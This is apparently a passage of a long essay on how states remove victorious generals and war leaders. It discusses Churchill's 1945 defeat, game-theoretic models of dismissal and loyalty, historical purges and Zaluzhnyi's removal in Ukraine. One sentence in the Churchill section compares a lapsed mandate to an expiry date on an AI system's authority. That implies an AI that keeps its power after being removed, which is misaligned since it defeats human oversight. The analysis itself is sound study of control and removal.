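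Memories of the 1930s also hurt the Conservatives, who had governed for most of the decade, with high unemployment and a policy of appeasing Hitler. Voters had already lived through both when Chamberlain held his lead in February 1940, so their judgement of these events seems to have changed afterwards. After the evacuation from Dunkirk, the pamphlet *Guilty Men* blamed Conservative leaders for leaving the country unprepared, and full employment in wartime suggested that unemployment had not been inevitable. Churchill had opposed appeasement, but he now led the party that had carried it out. The Conservative politician Harold Macmillan said that people had voted against the ghost of Chamberlain, not against Churchill.

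Labour's leaders had run much of the home front during the war, which may have made the party seem a less risky alternative than if they had spent those years in opposition. Ernest Bevin was Minister of Labour, Herbert Morrison was Home Secretary and Hugh Dalton ran the Board of Trade, while Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, concentrated on the war. Bogdanor thinks that Labour earned credit both for the coalition's work and for having opposed the governments of the 1930s. The coalition also gave Churchill's rivals five years to show that they could do his job, although Attlee himself remained obscure, and only 2 per cent named him when pollsters asked in 1942 who should succeed Churchill.

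This record made Churchill's first election broadcast, on 4 June, look absurd. He said that a socialist government would "have to fall back on some form of Gestapo", though weeks earlier he had wanted to keep the same socialists in his cabinet. His wife had begged him to cut the passage. Mass-Observation reported general distress, and in one constituency seven in ten people disapproved of the broadcast. But it almost certainly did not lose him the election. Polls showed that 84 per cent of voters had made up their minds before the campaign began, and Labour's lead fell between February and July. The Conservatives might have recovered a little more without the broadcast, but Labour's lead was too large to overcome.

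Labour won 61 per cent of the seats with 48 per cent of the vote, partly because of where it gained support. Bogdanor found a swing of only 2 points in Glasgow but around 23 points in the suburbs of London and Birmingham, where many middle-class voters switched to Labour. Labour already held many working-class seats, so these suburban gains gave it a landslide. The electoral system alone did not remove Churchill. Had seats been proportional to votes, the Conservatives and their allies would have had about 40 per cent of the House, and even the support of every Liberal would have left them just short of a majority.

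### Gratitude for the war and a mandate for the peace

British voters choose a member for their own constituency, and the party with the most members normally provides the prime minister. They could not vote both for Churchill as a war leader and for Labour's housing policy. Sinclair reproduces an election picture with the caption "You can't vote for Churchill unless you live in Woodford", his constituency outside London. The Conservatives tried to get round this by putting his face on posters with the words "Help him finish the job". Churchill told troops overseas that a vote for Labour or the Liberals was a vote against him, according to the International Churchill Society's *July election turns out the Conservatives* (2015). He was right that such votes counted against his staying in office, though a few voters may have believed that he would remain prime minister whichever party won.

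People had for some time distinguished between Churchill as war leader and Churchill as party leader. During a by-election in Brighton in February 1944, Churchill wrote a letter accusing an independent candidate of trying to "swindle" the electorate by invoking his name, but the independent still won 45 per cent of the vote. Government monitors found people saying that there was a great difference between his two roles and that they would like him to keep out of party politics. Attlee used the same distinction in his reply to the Gestapo broadcast. He said Churchill had wanted to show voters the difference between the leader of a united nation and the leader of the Conservatives, in case gratitude tempted them to go on following him.

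Sinclair is harsher, arguing that Churchill's popularity peaked in 1943 and that by the election people felt little for him except gratitude for 1940. Many thought him too old and tired to lead the country in peacetime, and some had come to see him as dictatorial. In Woodford, where Labour and the Liberals did not stand against Churchill, an unknown independent won more than 10,000 votes, which might support her view. But Labour supporters had no candidate of their own, so some of those votes were probably against his party rather than him. His 83 per cent approval in May is also hard to reconcile with a wholesale rejection of him. Bogdanor thinks the Conservatives might have done even worse without Churchill.

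Many people would have preferred the coalition to continue after the war. A Gallup poll reported by Time during the coalition's dispute over housing found that 35 per cent wanted this, while 26 per cent wanted a Labour government and 12 per cent a Conservative one. Once Labour had left the coalition, its supporters had to choose between the parties. Labour's voters also disagreed about how much change they wanted. In July, 56 per cent told Gallup that the result meant the British people wanted sweeping changes such as nationalisation, and 29 per cent that they wanted the existing lines run more efficiently, according to the UK Data Archive's *British Institute of Public Opinion Polls, 1945*. Respondents were interpreting the result rather than stating their own wishes. Bogdanor believes that most voters wanted limited reforms and feared losing what the war had given them.

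### Removal by expiry

A commander ordinarily keeps his post until a ruler acts to dismiss him, but Churchill's Parliament would have ended by law unless it was extended. Anyone who wanted to extend it had to find a majority every year and explain why an election was still impossible. After May 1945 the old reasons no longer held, because officials had compiled new electoral registers and the bombing had stopped.

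The five-year limit was a weaker protection than it appears, and it worked partly because Churchill accepted it. Parliament could change the limit by passing another act, and the Conservatives alone had a majority of more than 100. In January 1944 only 12 per cent of the public wanted an election within a few months, and 36 per cent wanted to wait until a year after Germany's defeat. If Churchill had insisted that the war with Japan required another extension, he might have got one. But he had told the House that he could think of nothing "more odious" than carrying on with so old a Parliament, and he kept to that view after Labour refused to join him.

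Two attempts to replace Attlee in the same weeks show how much harder it is to remove a leader whose term is not expiring. Just before the campaign, Harold Laski, the chairman of Labour's National Executive, wrote to Attlee asking him to resign for the good of the party, and compared the change to Churchill replacing General Auchinleck with General Montgomery before the battle of El Alamein. Attlee replied that he had noted the contents of the letter, but he did not resign. On 26 July Morrison argued that the party should elect a leader before anyone accepted office from the King, but Attlee went to the palace anyway.

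The handover went quickly. Churchill had invited Attlee to the conference of Allied leaders at Potsdam, as PoliticsHome's *From the jaws of victory* describes, so his successor already knew what Britain was negotiating. Churchill told an aide that the voters had the right to choose as they pleased and that this was what the country had been fighting for. He also told Eden that he would never sit in the Cabinet Room again, but he kept his seat in Parliament, led the opposition for six years and became prime minister again after the 1951 election. The Conversation's *How Winston Churchill lost the 1945 election* notes that he never led his party to a majority of the votes. A defeated party leader who can try again at the next election has a good reason to respect the result.

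Two French war leaders also lost power soon after a victory. Georges Clemenceau, prime minister at the end of the First World War, let his supporters put him forward for the presidency in January 1920. Members of parliament preferred Paul Deschanel in a preliminary ballot, and Clemenceau withdrew, resigned as prime minister and retired. Charles de Gaulle, who led the provisional government after the liberation of France, resigned in January 1946 after quarrelling with the parties in the elected assembly. He seems to have expected the country to call him back soon, but he returned only in 1958, when a revolt by settlers and army officers in Algeria had brought the government close to collapse. Unlike Churchill's, his return depended on the army's disobedience as well as on votes.

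### A war leader without an army of his own

Churchill directed the British war effort as both prime minister and Minister of Defence, but he had no troops personally loyal to him. His orders passed through the chiefs of staff to forces that served the Crown and would take the same orders from Attlee. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a leader with no forces has no chance of winning a coup, so he will submit no matter how little he would keep by doing so. Churchill probably did sincerely respect elections, but he had no means of defying the result in 1945.

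According to Lexden, in *Churchill's unexpected election disaster*, Joseph Stalin told Churchill's private secretary at Potsdam that the government would of course have fixed the result. The suspicion had some basis, since the ballots lay uncounted for three weeks while Churchill's caretaker government was in office. But to fix the vote, Churchill would have needed the help of election officials all over the country, who answered to the law and not to him.

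The election also came when replacing Churchill was relatively safe. Germany, which had threatened to invade Britain, had surrendered, and Labour had promised to finish the war in Asia. Voters might have hesitated more in 1941, when no general election was held. The case is therefore good evidence that a country can remove a highly popular war leader when his term ends, provided that the armed forces and officials already take orders from whoever holds his office. It is of little use for judging what would happen with a commander whose soldiers would follow him after his authority had lapsed, as Caesar's did when his command in Gaul was running out. An expiry date on an AI system's authority would likewise work only if people stopped acting on its orders when the date came.

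## What awaits a dismissed commander

Churchill could fight the next election after he lost office in 1945, but the fates of dismissed generals have ranged from a pension to murder. The loyalty threshold in McMahon and Slantchev's model implies that a general who expects the worst has more reason to rebel than one who expects a comfortable retirement. His expectations can also affect how he fights, long before anyone tries to remove him. In the working paper *Rulers and Generals*, Kedziora and Stone (2009) use this effect to explain why democracies win more of their wars than autocracies do. They argue that a democratic government can credibly promise its generals a safe retirement because the law limits what it can do to them, so its generals can safely use their own judgement.

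### How fear of punishment changes a general's decisions

In Kedziora and Stone's model, a ruler (she) employs a general (he) and has a replacement available. Each man may be competent or incompetent, and nobody, including the men themselves, knows which. Before a battle, conditions are equally likely to favour attack or defence. The general privately reads them, always correctly if he is competent and correctly only half the time if he is not. If he defends, the front stays where it is and nobody learns anything about his ability. If he attacks, the front moves and the ruler, who never sees his reading, judges him by the result. She then keeps him or brings in the replacement, and whoever commands next chooses again between attack and defence.

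The general cares somewhat about the outcome of the war. He also gains b if he keeps his command and suffers a penalty d if he loses it. He cannot rebel in this model, so his only choice is how to fight. (In McMahon and Slantchev's model, b covers everything the general gets from the existing order.)

When the war is nearly lost, the ruler wants the general to attack whatever his own assessment, because she has little left to lose. When it is nearly won, she wants him to hold what he has. In between, she wants him to act on his assessment, and the model is about whether he will. She has trouble ensuring this because she always prefers the general she thinks more likely to be competent, so she cannot credibly promise to keep one she has come to doubt or threaten to dismiss one who is better than any available replacement.

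Kedziora and Stone give no numerical example, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose an attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time in favourable conditions and 20 per cent of the time in unfavourable ones, and the general has an even chance of being competent. His chance of winning is then 65 per cent after a favourable reading and 35 per cent after an unfavourable one. As a patriot, he values a victory at 10 and a defeat at −10, and he values keeping his command at 1. The ruler keeps a general who wins and dismisses one who loses. When he does not attack, she keeps him if she thinks he is better than the replacement and dismisses him if she thinks he is worse.

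| Ruler's opinion of the general | Penalty for dismissal | Favourable reading: attack or hold | Unfavourable reading: attack or hold | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the replacement | 2 | 2.95 or 1 | −3.95 or 1 | Follows his reading |
| Better than the replacement | 20 | −3.35 or 1 | −15.65 or 1 | Never attacks |
| Worse than the replacement | 2 | 2.95 or −2 | −3.95 or −2 | Follows his reading |
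| Worse than the replacement | 20 | −3.35 or −20 | −15.65 or −20 | Always attacks |

If the penalty for dismissal is light, a general uses his judgement, even when holding back will cost him his post. If it is severe, a general the ruler prefers to the replacement never attacks, because he is sure to keep his post as long as he risks nothing. A general the ruler trusts less than the replacement attacks regardless of what he observes, since doing nothing brings certain punishment. Kedziora and Stone therefore expect autocrats' generals to miss opportunities while in favour and to gamble once out of it. A single defeat, perhaps caused by bad luck, can lower the ruler's opinion of a general and start a series of gambles that ends in disaster.

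A ruler usually prefers a commander who has won several victories in a row. But if she is harsh, he has the strongest reason to stop fighting, so she may get little further use from the talent that makes him dangerous to her.

In the model, a general who cares only about his career is easier to manage than a patriot. If neither the general nor his possible replacement cares about the war, neither will risk an attack in the second round, so the ruler doesn't mind which of them commands. She can therefore credibly threaten to dismiss an inactive general some of the time, and by choosing the right frequency she can make him act on his reading of the situation. With patriotic generals she does mind who commands next, so some of her threats and promises aren't credible.

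### Churchill's generals and Hitler's

Kedziora and Stone illustrate the model with two Second World War leaders who thought their generals too cautious. General Archibald Wavell, Churchill's commander in the Middle East, captured more than 110,000 Italian soldiers in the winter of 1940–41. Churchill pressed him to attack Rommel's German and Italian forces in Libya, and Wavell did so in June 1941 after warning that the British tanks would be at a disadvantage. The attack failed, and Churchill replaced him with General Claude Auchinleck. When Auchinleck refused to attack that September, Churchill summoned him to London. Auchinleck's reasons did not convince Churchill, but he gave way, feeling that "even if wrong he was still the best man". Churchill dismissed Auchinleck in August 1942, after defeats at Gazala and Tobruk. Neither general suffered much for losing his command. Wavell took over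 the army in India and later became viceroy, and Auchinleck returned to the Indian command in 1943.

Hitler dismissed the commanders of all three army groups in Russia after the failure to take Moscow in December 1941, although their forces had taken 3.3 million prisoners in five months. He also dismissed General Heinz Guderian for withdrawing without permission, and stripped General Erich Hoepner of his rank, pension and decorations. The regime imprisoned General Hans von Sponeck and executed him in 1944. When Soviet forces surrounded the Sixth Army at Stalingrad in November 1942, General Friedrich Paulus's staff urged him to break out against Hitler's orders. Paulus reportedly answered, "I will obey", and the army was lost.

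The comparison is suggestive, but it has several weaknesses. Kedziora and Stone call Rommel the most striking counter-example, since he took extraordinary risks, disobeyed orders and lost battles without being punished. They suggest that Hitler admired him and was too busy with Russia to pay much attention to Africa. (Rommel did later take poison to avoid a trial, but the trial would have been over the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler.) Wavell is also an imperfect fit, because Kedziora and Stone present him as a general who preferred dismissal to acting against his judgement, yet he launched the attack he had doubts about.

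Hitler's penalties were also less uniform than the contrast implies. Fedor von Bock and Gerd von Rundstedt, two of the army group commanders he dismissed in 1941, hold new commands later in Kedziora and Stone's account. Stalingrad is also an awkward illustration of the model, which treats defence as the safe choice, because holding the position there was the risky choice and Hitler had ordered it directly.

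Kedziora and Stone had not yet tested their argument statistically when they wrote the paper. They cite research by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam that found better leadership and more initiative in the armies of democracies, as they would expect, though better education might produce the same result. The Soviet Union is a harder case for them because it won the war, even though they say its army would provide equally stark examples of harsh control. Fear of punishment may make an army fight less well, but a state with enough men and tanks can absorb some of that loss.

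### How much a victory proves

The model includes a rule for updating the ruler's belief in a general after a battle. Let μ be the probability that she gave to his being competent beforehand. Let p₁ be the chance of the result she has seen if conditions favoured an attack, and p₀ its chance if they did not. If he attacked because his reading was favourable, her new belief is

p₁μ / [p₁μ + ½(p₁ + p₀)(1 − μ)]

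The first term in the denominator covers a competent general, who attacks only when conditions are right. The second covers an incompetent general, who judges conditions no better than a coin toss would and therefore gets the average of the two chances.

With the same illustrative odds, a competent general wins with probability 0.8 and an incompetent one with probability 0.5. If her initial belief that the general is competent is μ = 0.5, a victory raises it to 0.4/0.65, or 0.62, and a defeat lowers it to 0.1/0.35, or 0.29. The defeat changes her opinion more because a competent general rarely loses, while an incompetent one loses half the time.

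The model has only two rounds, but if the same rule applies to a longer series of battles, three victories in a row raise her belief to about 0.80. A defeat in the fourth battle returns it to 0.62, its level after the first victory. Under this rule, a famous general's reputation should be more fragile than it usually is in practice. MacArthur's, for example, survived his defeat in Korea.

The ruler's belief after a victory also depends on how hard the battle was. If the enemy was so weak that any attack would have succeeded eight times in ten, p₁ and p₀ are both 0.8 and a victory leaves the ruler's belief at 0.5. Machiavelli's prince uses this when he attributes his general's success to the enemy's cowardice. The ruler also learns nothing from the victory of a general who would have attacked whatever his reading, since a competent general who ignores his reading wins no more often than an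 incompetent one. A ruler who frightens her generals into attacking therefore loses her best evidence about which of them are competent. She may still keep a general who wins, because his attack can bring the war so close to its end that replacing him would make no difference.

In the model, the ruler replaces a general only if she thinks the other man is more likely to be competent. If she began with the same opinion of both, one victory puts the serving general ahead, and after three victories a replacement would need a probability of competence above 0.80. A winner will therefore rarely lose his command for incompetence, and a government that wants him gone needs another reason, such as his politics, his disobedience, the cost of his methods or his popularity. The Joint Chiefs, for instance, did not base their case for dismissing MacArthur on poor generalship. Such reasons can be good,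 but they are harder to explain to soldiers and voters who judge a commander by his results.

A winning general's skill matters less once victory is close. In the model, either general would then hold his position, so the ruler can replace a good general without losing any military advantage. However, the end of a war may also be when the general is most tempted to resist dismissal.

### Generals whom autocrats removed

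Autocrats have varied widely in how they treated their victorious commanders, and some have made it believable that a commander could leave comfortably. Kedziora and Stone, however, assume that autocrats cannot commit themselves to treating a dismissed general well.

In 960 China's ruling dynasty sent the general Zhao Kuangyin north against an invasion. On the way his troops mutinied, put a yellow imperial robe on him and proclaimed him emperor. He founded the Song dynasty and ruled as Emperor Taizu. According to the traditional story, in 961 he invited Shi Shouxin and other commanders of the palace army to drink with him and told them that he could not sleep. They protested their loyalty. He asked what they would do if their own followers dressed one of them in yellow, and advised them to give up their commands and enjoy land, money and wine instead. He also offered to join their families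 to his by marriage. The next day they all pleaded illness and resigned, and he gave them rich rewards and posts in the provinces.

Historians doubt parts of this story. The surviving versions date from decades later, and the emperor's mother had died that summer, when a drinking party would have broken the court's mourning. There is better evidence for the change of commands than for the conversation. Shi Shouxin died a wealthy man in 984, and his son married one of the emperor's daughters. Such marriages helped make the promise credible, since Taizu would have harmed his own relatives by breaking it. He also removed the generals from the palace army at once, so they had to be satisfied with the bargain only briefly before they lost the means to reject it.

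Emperor Justinian of the Eastern Roman Empire treated his general Belisarius less consistently. Belisarius conquered the Vandal kingdom in North Africa in 533–534. When officers accused him of wanting to rule there himself, he sailed back to Constantinople, and Justinian rewarded him with a triumph and a consulship. In 540 the Goths in Italy offered to make Belisarius emperor in the West. He pretended to accept, entered their capital, Ravenna, and then kept it for Justinian, who recalled him and gave him no triumph. Two years later, when Justinian was ill with plague, informers claimed that Belisarius had discussed the succession. He lost his command, his household troops and much of his money. Justinian later sent him back to Italy, but with too few men to win.

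Belisarius obeyed every recall. The generous reception after his first recall may have encouraged him to accept the second, but he also stayed loyal after the court had taken his property, so bad treatment does not always lead a commander to rebel. It may still have hurt the war effort. Belisarius achieved little in his second Italian command, and the fighting continued for years, though the plague and a war with Persia also kept Justinian short of soldiers. Most of the details come from the historian Procopius, who had been Belisarius's secretary and hated Justinian's court.

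Albrecht von Wallenstein is a closer comparison, because the same emperor dismissed him twice. Wallenstein had raised a huge army for Emperor Ferdinand II in the Thirty Years' War, largely on his own credit. The leading German princes feared it, and in 1630 they persuaded Ferdinand to dismiss him. Wallenstein received the emperor's envoys politely and went home to his great estates in Bohemia. After the Swedes destroyed the main Catholic army at Breitenfeld in 1631, Ferdinand had to ask him to return and gave him wide powers.

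Wallenstein then spent much of 1633 in secret talks with the enemy and resisted orders from Vienna. In January 1634 he had dozens of his officers sign a promise to stand by him. Ferdinand secretly dismissed him later that month and authorised other generals to capture or kill him. They won over most of the army before the order became public. Wallenstein fled towards the Swedes with a small force, and on 25 February a group of officers killed him at Eger, now Cheb in the Czech Republic.

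Wallenstein probably accepted his dismissal in 1630 partly because he could expect a safe retirement. By 1634 he had given Emperor Ferdinand grounds for a charge of treason and could hardly expect the same treatment again. Historians still disagree about whether he meant to change sides, make peace on the emperor's behalf or protect himself. His position also differed in other ways, so comparing 1630 with 1634 does not isolate the effect of the penalty. But Ferdinand's method is consistent with the earlier calculation that a harsh ruler must disarm a general almost completely before the general learns what the ruler intends.

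The Soviet marshal Georgy Zhukov led the capture of Berlin, accepted Germany's surrender and took the salute at the victory parade in Moscow. In June 1946 Joseph Stalin removed him as commander of the ground forces and sent him to a provincial command in Odessa, accusing him of claiming credit for operations in which he had played no part. Stalin's police had tortured the head of the air force, Alexander Novikov, into giving evidence against Zhukov, but other marshals told Stalin they did not believe Zhukov was a traitor. Stalin moved him to a still more remote command in the Urals in 1948 and never put him on trial.

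This demotion kept a gifted general available and allowed his career to recover. After Stalin's death in 1953, Zhukov returned to Moscow, helped to arrest the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and became defence minister in 1955. In June 1957 he supported Nikita Khrushchev against rivals who were trying to depose him, and had members of the party's Central Committee flown to Moscow to vote. Having helped to save Khrushchev, Zhukov might also be able to remove him. That October, while Zhukov was visiting Yugoslavia and Albania, Khrushchev arranged his dismissal. The party accused him of weakening its control over the army and encouraging his own personality cult. He kept his rank and received a pension, but never held another post. His earlier demotion, like Obote's demotion of Amin in Uganda, left a dangerous general among soldiers, whereas Khrushchev retired him altogether.

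### Zaluzhnyi's dismissal and his embassy in London

President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine dismissed his commander-in-chief, General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, in February 2024, two years into Russia's full-scale invasion. Zaluzhnyi had led the country's defence in 2022 and was a national hero. His successor, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has since lost the post too.

Zelensky publicly spoke of renewing the army's leadership, but commentators had already suggested other motives for dismissing Zaluzhnyi. The Bulwark's *Zelensky Is Reportedly Planning a Big Army Leadership Shakeup*, written by an American veteran just before the dismissal became official, listed several. Zaluzhnyi had told The Economist that the war was a "stalemate" and that his plan to wear the Russians down had been a mistake. He reportedly wanted mass mobilisation, which Zelensky opposed because of its cost and politics. A poll had also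 found that Ukrainians trusted Zaluzhnyi more than Zelensky, so Zelensky might have seen him as a rival. The 2023 counteroffensive had failed to break through, and the article suggested that this might be either the main reason for the dismissal or "the most convenient excuse".

An outsider cannot tell these motives apart. The failed counteroffensive gave Zelensky a military reason that he would not have had in late 2022, after Ukraine had recovered large areas. On the illustrative odds used above, two victories followed by a defeat leave a ruler's confidence in her general almost exactly where it was before the first victory. Ukrainians did not lower their opinion of Zaluzhnyi in this way, so he may have been harder to dismiss because his public standing was higher than a strict judgement of his record would support.

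The unofficial reasons for a dismissal also matter to soldiers. A writer in The Bulwark who served in Iraq and Afghanistan says that troops who do not know why a general has gone find it hard to judge whether the change was wise. He saw one change help for a time, when General David Petraeus replaced General George Casey in Iraq. But in the year before Kabul fell, Afghanistan's president replaced commanders so often that the writer could not keep track of them.

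According to Багровий's *Залужний* (2026), Zaluzhnyi left quietly and has been ambassador to the United Kingdom since 2024. The post gave him an honourable position far from the army and Kyiv politics. Gândul's *Șansele lui Zelenski de a rămâne președinte după război* repeats a report in The Guardian that Zaluzhnyi declined to join Zelensky's team but promised not to criticise the president publicly until the fighting ends. If so, the arrangement benefited both men during the war.

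Zaluzhnyi's embassy posting has not reduced his popularity. In January 2026, 72 per cent of Ukrainians trusted him and 62 per cent trusted Zelensky, according to a Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) survey reported by Gândul. The gap was wider that summer in a Socis institute survey, taken soon after the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, lost his job. Zelensky came only sixth for trust, according to Bluewin's *Poll*. He had regained some ground by October in a Rating Group poll (Interfax-Ukraine, *Zaluzhny enjoys highest trust rating among Ukrainians at 64%*, 2026), and the company's next poll, in late November, found a further improvement (24tv.ua, *Зеленский, Залужный или Буданов*, 2026).

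| Survey in 2026 | Trust Zaluzhnyi (%) | Trust Zelensky (%) | Would vote for Zaluzhnyi (%) | Would vote for Zelensky (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIIS, January | 72 | 62 | – | – |
| Socis, 28 July to 2 August | 65 | 43 | – | – |
| Sociopolis, 16 to 21 September | – | – | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| Rating Group, 3 to 5 October | 64 | 53 | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| Institute for Social and Political Psychology, 3 to 14 November | – | – | 17.1 | 17.2 |
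| Rating Group, 25 and 26 November | 65 | 59 | 18.6 | 31.0 |

The companies use different questions and samples, so the two Rating Group surveys give the safest comparison over time. NV's *Что с рейтингами украинских политиков* (2026) attributes Zelensky's recovery between them mainly to his firmness under American pressure in the peace negotiations, and partly to successful military operations such as a strike on the Crimean Bridge. It attributes Zaluzhnyi's steady lead to his fame as a war hero and, more recently, his distance from domestic political quarrels. Trust in Fedorov, who had no post abroad, fell from 38 to 31 per cent between October and November, partly, according to NV, because he did not react to the tension with the United States or to the corruption scandals at home. Zaluzhnyi's post as ambassador gave him a good reason to stay out of domestic disputes, so a posting abroad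 may preserve the popularity that made a general a threat.

The last two columns show that many people who trust Zaluzhnyi would not vote for him, at least in a first round with many candidates. British voters similarly approved of Churchill in 1945 but chose Labour. The November surveys also differ on Zaluzhnyi's chances. The Rating Group poll put him more than 12 points behind Zelensky, but the survey earlier in the month found them level, with 28.8 per cent undecided, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy, Zaluzhny backers lead rejection of Trump's war-cause claim*. In September ForUA's *Залужний випереджає Зеленського у можливому другому турі президентських виборів* (2026) reported that he would lead Zelensky in a run-off.

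Zaluzhnyi was still ambassador on 3 December 2026, when he called on Western countries to produce air defences faster after a Russian attack on Kyiv, as UA.News' *With its attacks on Kyiv, Russia is showing the West what could* (2026) reports. He has said that he does not plan to stand for president, that an election during the fighting would be unacceptable, and that he would announce any move into politics himself. He reportedly promised not to criticise Zelensky publicly until the fighting ends, so Zelensky may not face the full political consequences of dismissing Zaluzhnyi until the country is at peace.

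## Whom rulers dare to purge, and what the army loses

A ruler who fears a coup has a strong reason to remove his ablest officers, but trying to do so is very risky. Sudduth (2016) argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators purge strong officers mostly when a coup would probably fail. If she is right, a dictator who removes a powerful general without trouble was probably already fairly safe from him.

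Many researchers had assumed that dictators purge more as the threat of a coup grows. Sudduth objects to another view, that a purge can succeed only if the officers don't notice it in time, because rulers often purge in public. Saddam Hussein announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. A public dismissal marks the victim as a loser and discourages others from backing him.

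### How a purge makes a temporary weakness last

Sudduth's model has a dictator and a group of senior officers, who all know how strong the officers are and what the dictator is doing. Let q₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed now, and q₂ the chance that it would succeed later if he leaves the officers alone. The two can differ for reasons outside his control, such as the state of the economy. A purge of severity s cuts the later chance to q₂/(1 + s). It does not change the chance now, because dismissed officers keep their influence over their followers for a while and their replacements need time to take control. The officers wait, instead of rebelling at once, as long as

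q₂/(1 + s) ≥ q₁

The most severe purge that they will tolerate is therefore

s = q₂/q₁ − 1

Suppose, hypothetically, that a coup would have a 10% chance of succeeding now and a 40% chance next year. The dictator can purge up to s = 3, which lowers next year's chance to 10%. If the chance now is already 30%, the dictator can purge only up to s = 1/3, which lowers next year's chance to 30%. If the officers are at least as strong now as they will be later, they will not tolerate any purge.

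In both examples, a coup next year has exactly the same chance of success as one today. The dictator has stopped the officers from recovering, though he has not made them weaker than they were. A purge that meets no resistance is thus a sign that he was already strong, and it helps him stay strong.

A victorious general may prefer to act before his army demobilises, and Sudduth's model also implies this. In it, officers who will soon be weaker rebel even if the dictator dismisses nobody, because they know he will take advantage of them once they are weak. Sudduth notes that the dictator might buy them off, but not if their strength is about to fall far and fast. The model leaves out loyalty, law and the soldiers' wish to go home, so it cannot explain why many victorious armies have disbanded quietly.

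### Evidence from 438 dictators

Sudduth tested the argument with news reports on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She counted a dismissal as a purge if the officer was popular with other members of the elite, had opposed the ruler's policies or was suspected of plotting, but not if the dismissal was purely for incompetence. Purges took place in 320 of 3,200 leader-years (a leader-year is one leader's year in office).

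She treated the period just after a coup as a time when officers were temporarily weak. A leader who has seized power has shown that enough armed men support him, so officers who are unsure of one another hesitate to challenge him. The coup becomes weaker evidence of his support as alliances change. Leaders who had come to power by coup were less likely than others to fall to another coup during roughly their first three years, and more likely to purge the military during roughly their first six. Other leaders faced a high risk of a coup at the start and purged least then.

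In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969 and later dismissed three officers who had helped him do it. One of them, Major el Atta, tried to overthrow him, but other officers refused to join, and Nimeiry's supporters captured and executed the plotters.

These results held when Sudduth left out officers who had fought against the new leader, and in a stricter test that also left out those with ties to the old government. She ran these tests because the results could have simply meant that the winners of a coup punish the losers.

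In a second test, she estimated each leader's risk of losing power to a coup in a given year and compared it with the usual level in his country. Leaders purged more often, and removed more senior officers, when the risk was below that level. She reports that a one-unit rise in the risk multiplies the odds of a more serious purge by about 0.0001. One unit is the whole distance from no risk to certainty, so a difference of one percentage point changes the odds by only about a tenth. Leaders who purge in ten years out of a hundred would purge in about eleven if the risk fell by one point. In her graphs, a typical leader's risk stays at or below about 2.5 per cent a year, so even one point is a large change. Her evidence supports the direction of the effect better than it supports the claim that weakness in the army explains most purges.

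Baturo and Olar criticise this kind of research for treating relations between autocrats and their officials mainly as conflict, and warn that it can lump purges together with ordinary reshuffles. Sudduth's larger dataset partly meets the criticism by recording the reason for each of its 1,007 purges, along with the victims' positions and whether the ruler used violence. It relies on news reports, so it may miss quiet dismissals. Leaders who purged at all did so, on average, in more than one year in four. Violent purges were especially common under rulers who were former officers or rebels and had held power for more than ten years. They may have needed years to become strong enough to use violence, or they may have lasted so long because they were strong from the start.

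Rulers who wait to purge until their officers are weak may still target the more powerful among them. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, found that dictators were more likely to purge the first generation of a regime's elite, who have more bargaining power and better connections than those who come later.

It is harder to show that purges make rulers safer. Sudduth (2026) reports in *Double-Edged Swords* that a military purge within the past three years reduces the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the ruler by nearly 13 per cent. She does not say whether this fall is proportional or in percentage points. If it is proportional, a leader with a 2.5 per cent chance of losing power in a year would have about a 2.2 per cent chance after a purge. A fall of 13 points would make sense only for something much more common than a successful coup in a given year,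 such as the success of attempts already under way.

If dictators purge when their officers are weak, as her theory holds, that weakness could also explain why few successful removals follow. A ruler can also lose supporters by purging officers, and some researchers have found that purges increase the risk of a coup. However, *Military Purges and the Recurrence of Civil Conflict* (2016) found that regimes that had purged high-ranking officers were more likely to avoid a return to civil war.

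### What the army loses

A purge deprives the army of the dismissed officers' experience and can make those who remain less useful. According to Sudduth, rulers often promote loyal men over able ones, and officers who fear dismissal tell the ruler what he wants to hear. Frequent changes also prevent commanders from getting to know their troops and counterparts in other services, which makes complicated operations harder. These problems can compound, since a ruler who hears only good news will struggle to tell how much damage he has done.

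Sudduth found that authoritarian governments killed fewer civilians if they had purged more than 100 officers at once during the previous five years. Smaller purges, and purges of top officers, had no clear effect. She suggests that large purges make an army less able or less willing to carry out repression. Most victims of large purges are middle-ranking and junior officers, so the army may depend on them more than on its top generals for repression. The result is weak evidence about how purges affect an army's ability to fight a foreign enemy, which requires different skills.

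Stalin's purge of the Red Army in 1937 and 1938 is the standard example of a purge that damaged an army's performance in war. Just Security, a law and policy journal, recounts that the purge removed 13 of the 15 army commanders and killed three of the five marshals. The dead included Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the main author of a doctrine for combining tanks, aircraft and artillery deep behind enemy lines. The army also lost many of the officers who knew how to apply it. When the Soviet Union invaded Finland in November 1939, it suffered several times as many casualties as the Finns. Officers who had survived the purge waited for orders instead of using their judgement. The journal argues that the army's failure in Finland helped convince Hitler that he could defeat the Soviet Union quickly.

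The Red Army's rapid growth in the late 1930s also contributed to these failures, because it would have put inexperienced men in senior posts even without the purge. The purge was also an extreme case. Stalin removed most of the high command at once and killed many of the victims, so the army lost much more than it would if a ruler dismissed one famous general.

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers have to choose between loyalty and competence, since a ruler can entrust better weapons to able officers from a favoured group. When Syria received advanced T-72 tanks, for example, the first went to units commanded by members of President Assad's Alawite minority, including some of his relatives. This approach works only if the favoured group contains enough good officers.

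### Iraq after 1988

Saddam Hussein's treatment of his generals after the war with Iran is a test of what happens to able commanders once a ruler needs them less. Early in the war, many of his loyalist commanders proved incompetent. According to McMahon and Slantchev, he believed that a good member of his Baath party would also be a good soldier, so he had not knowingly chosen bad commanders. He replaced many who failed, and the army improved. Sudduth places the decisive change in 1987 and 1988, when Saddam began promoting officers on merit and let commanders train and communicate with one another. By then he had realised that he could lose power if Iraq was defeated.

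Caitlin Talmadge argues that a serious foreign threat makes such a ruler care more about competence. McMahon and Slantchev infer that, if she is right, Saddam should have gone back to favouring loyalists after the war, whereas their own model implies that he would have kept his ablest generals. To test this, they checked what had become, by 1990 or 1991, of the 27 other men who had served in the high command in 1987 or 1988.

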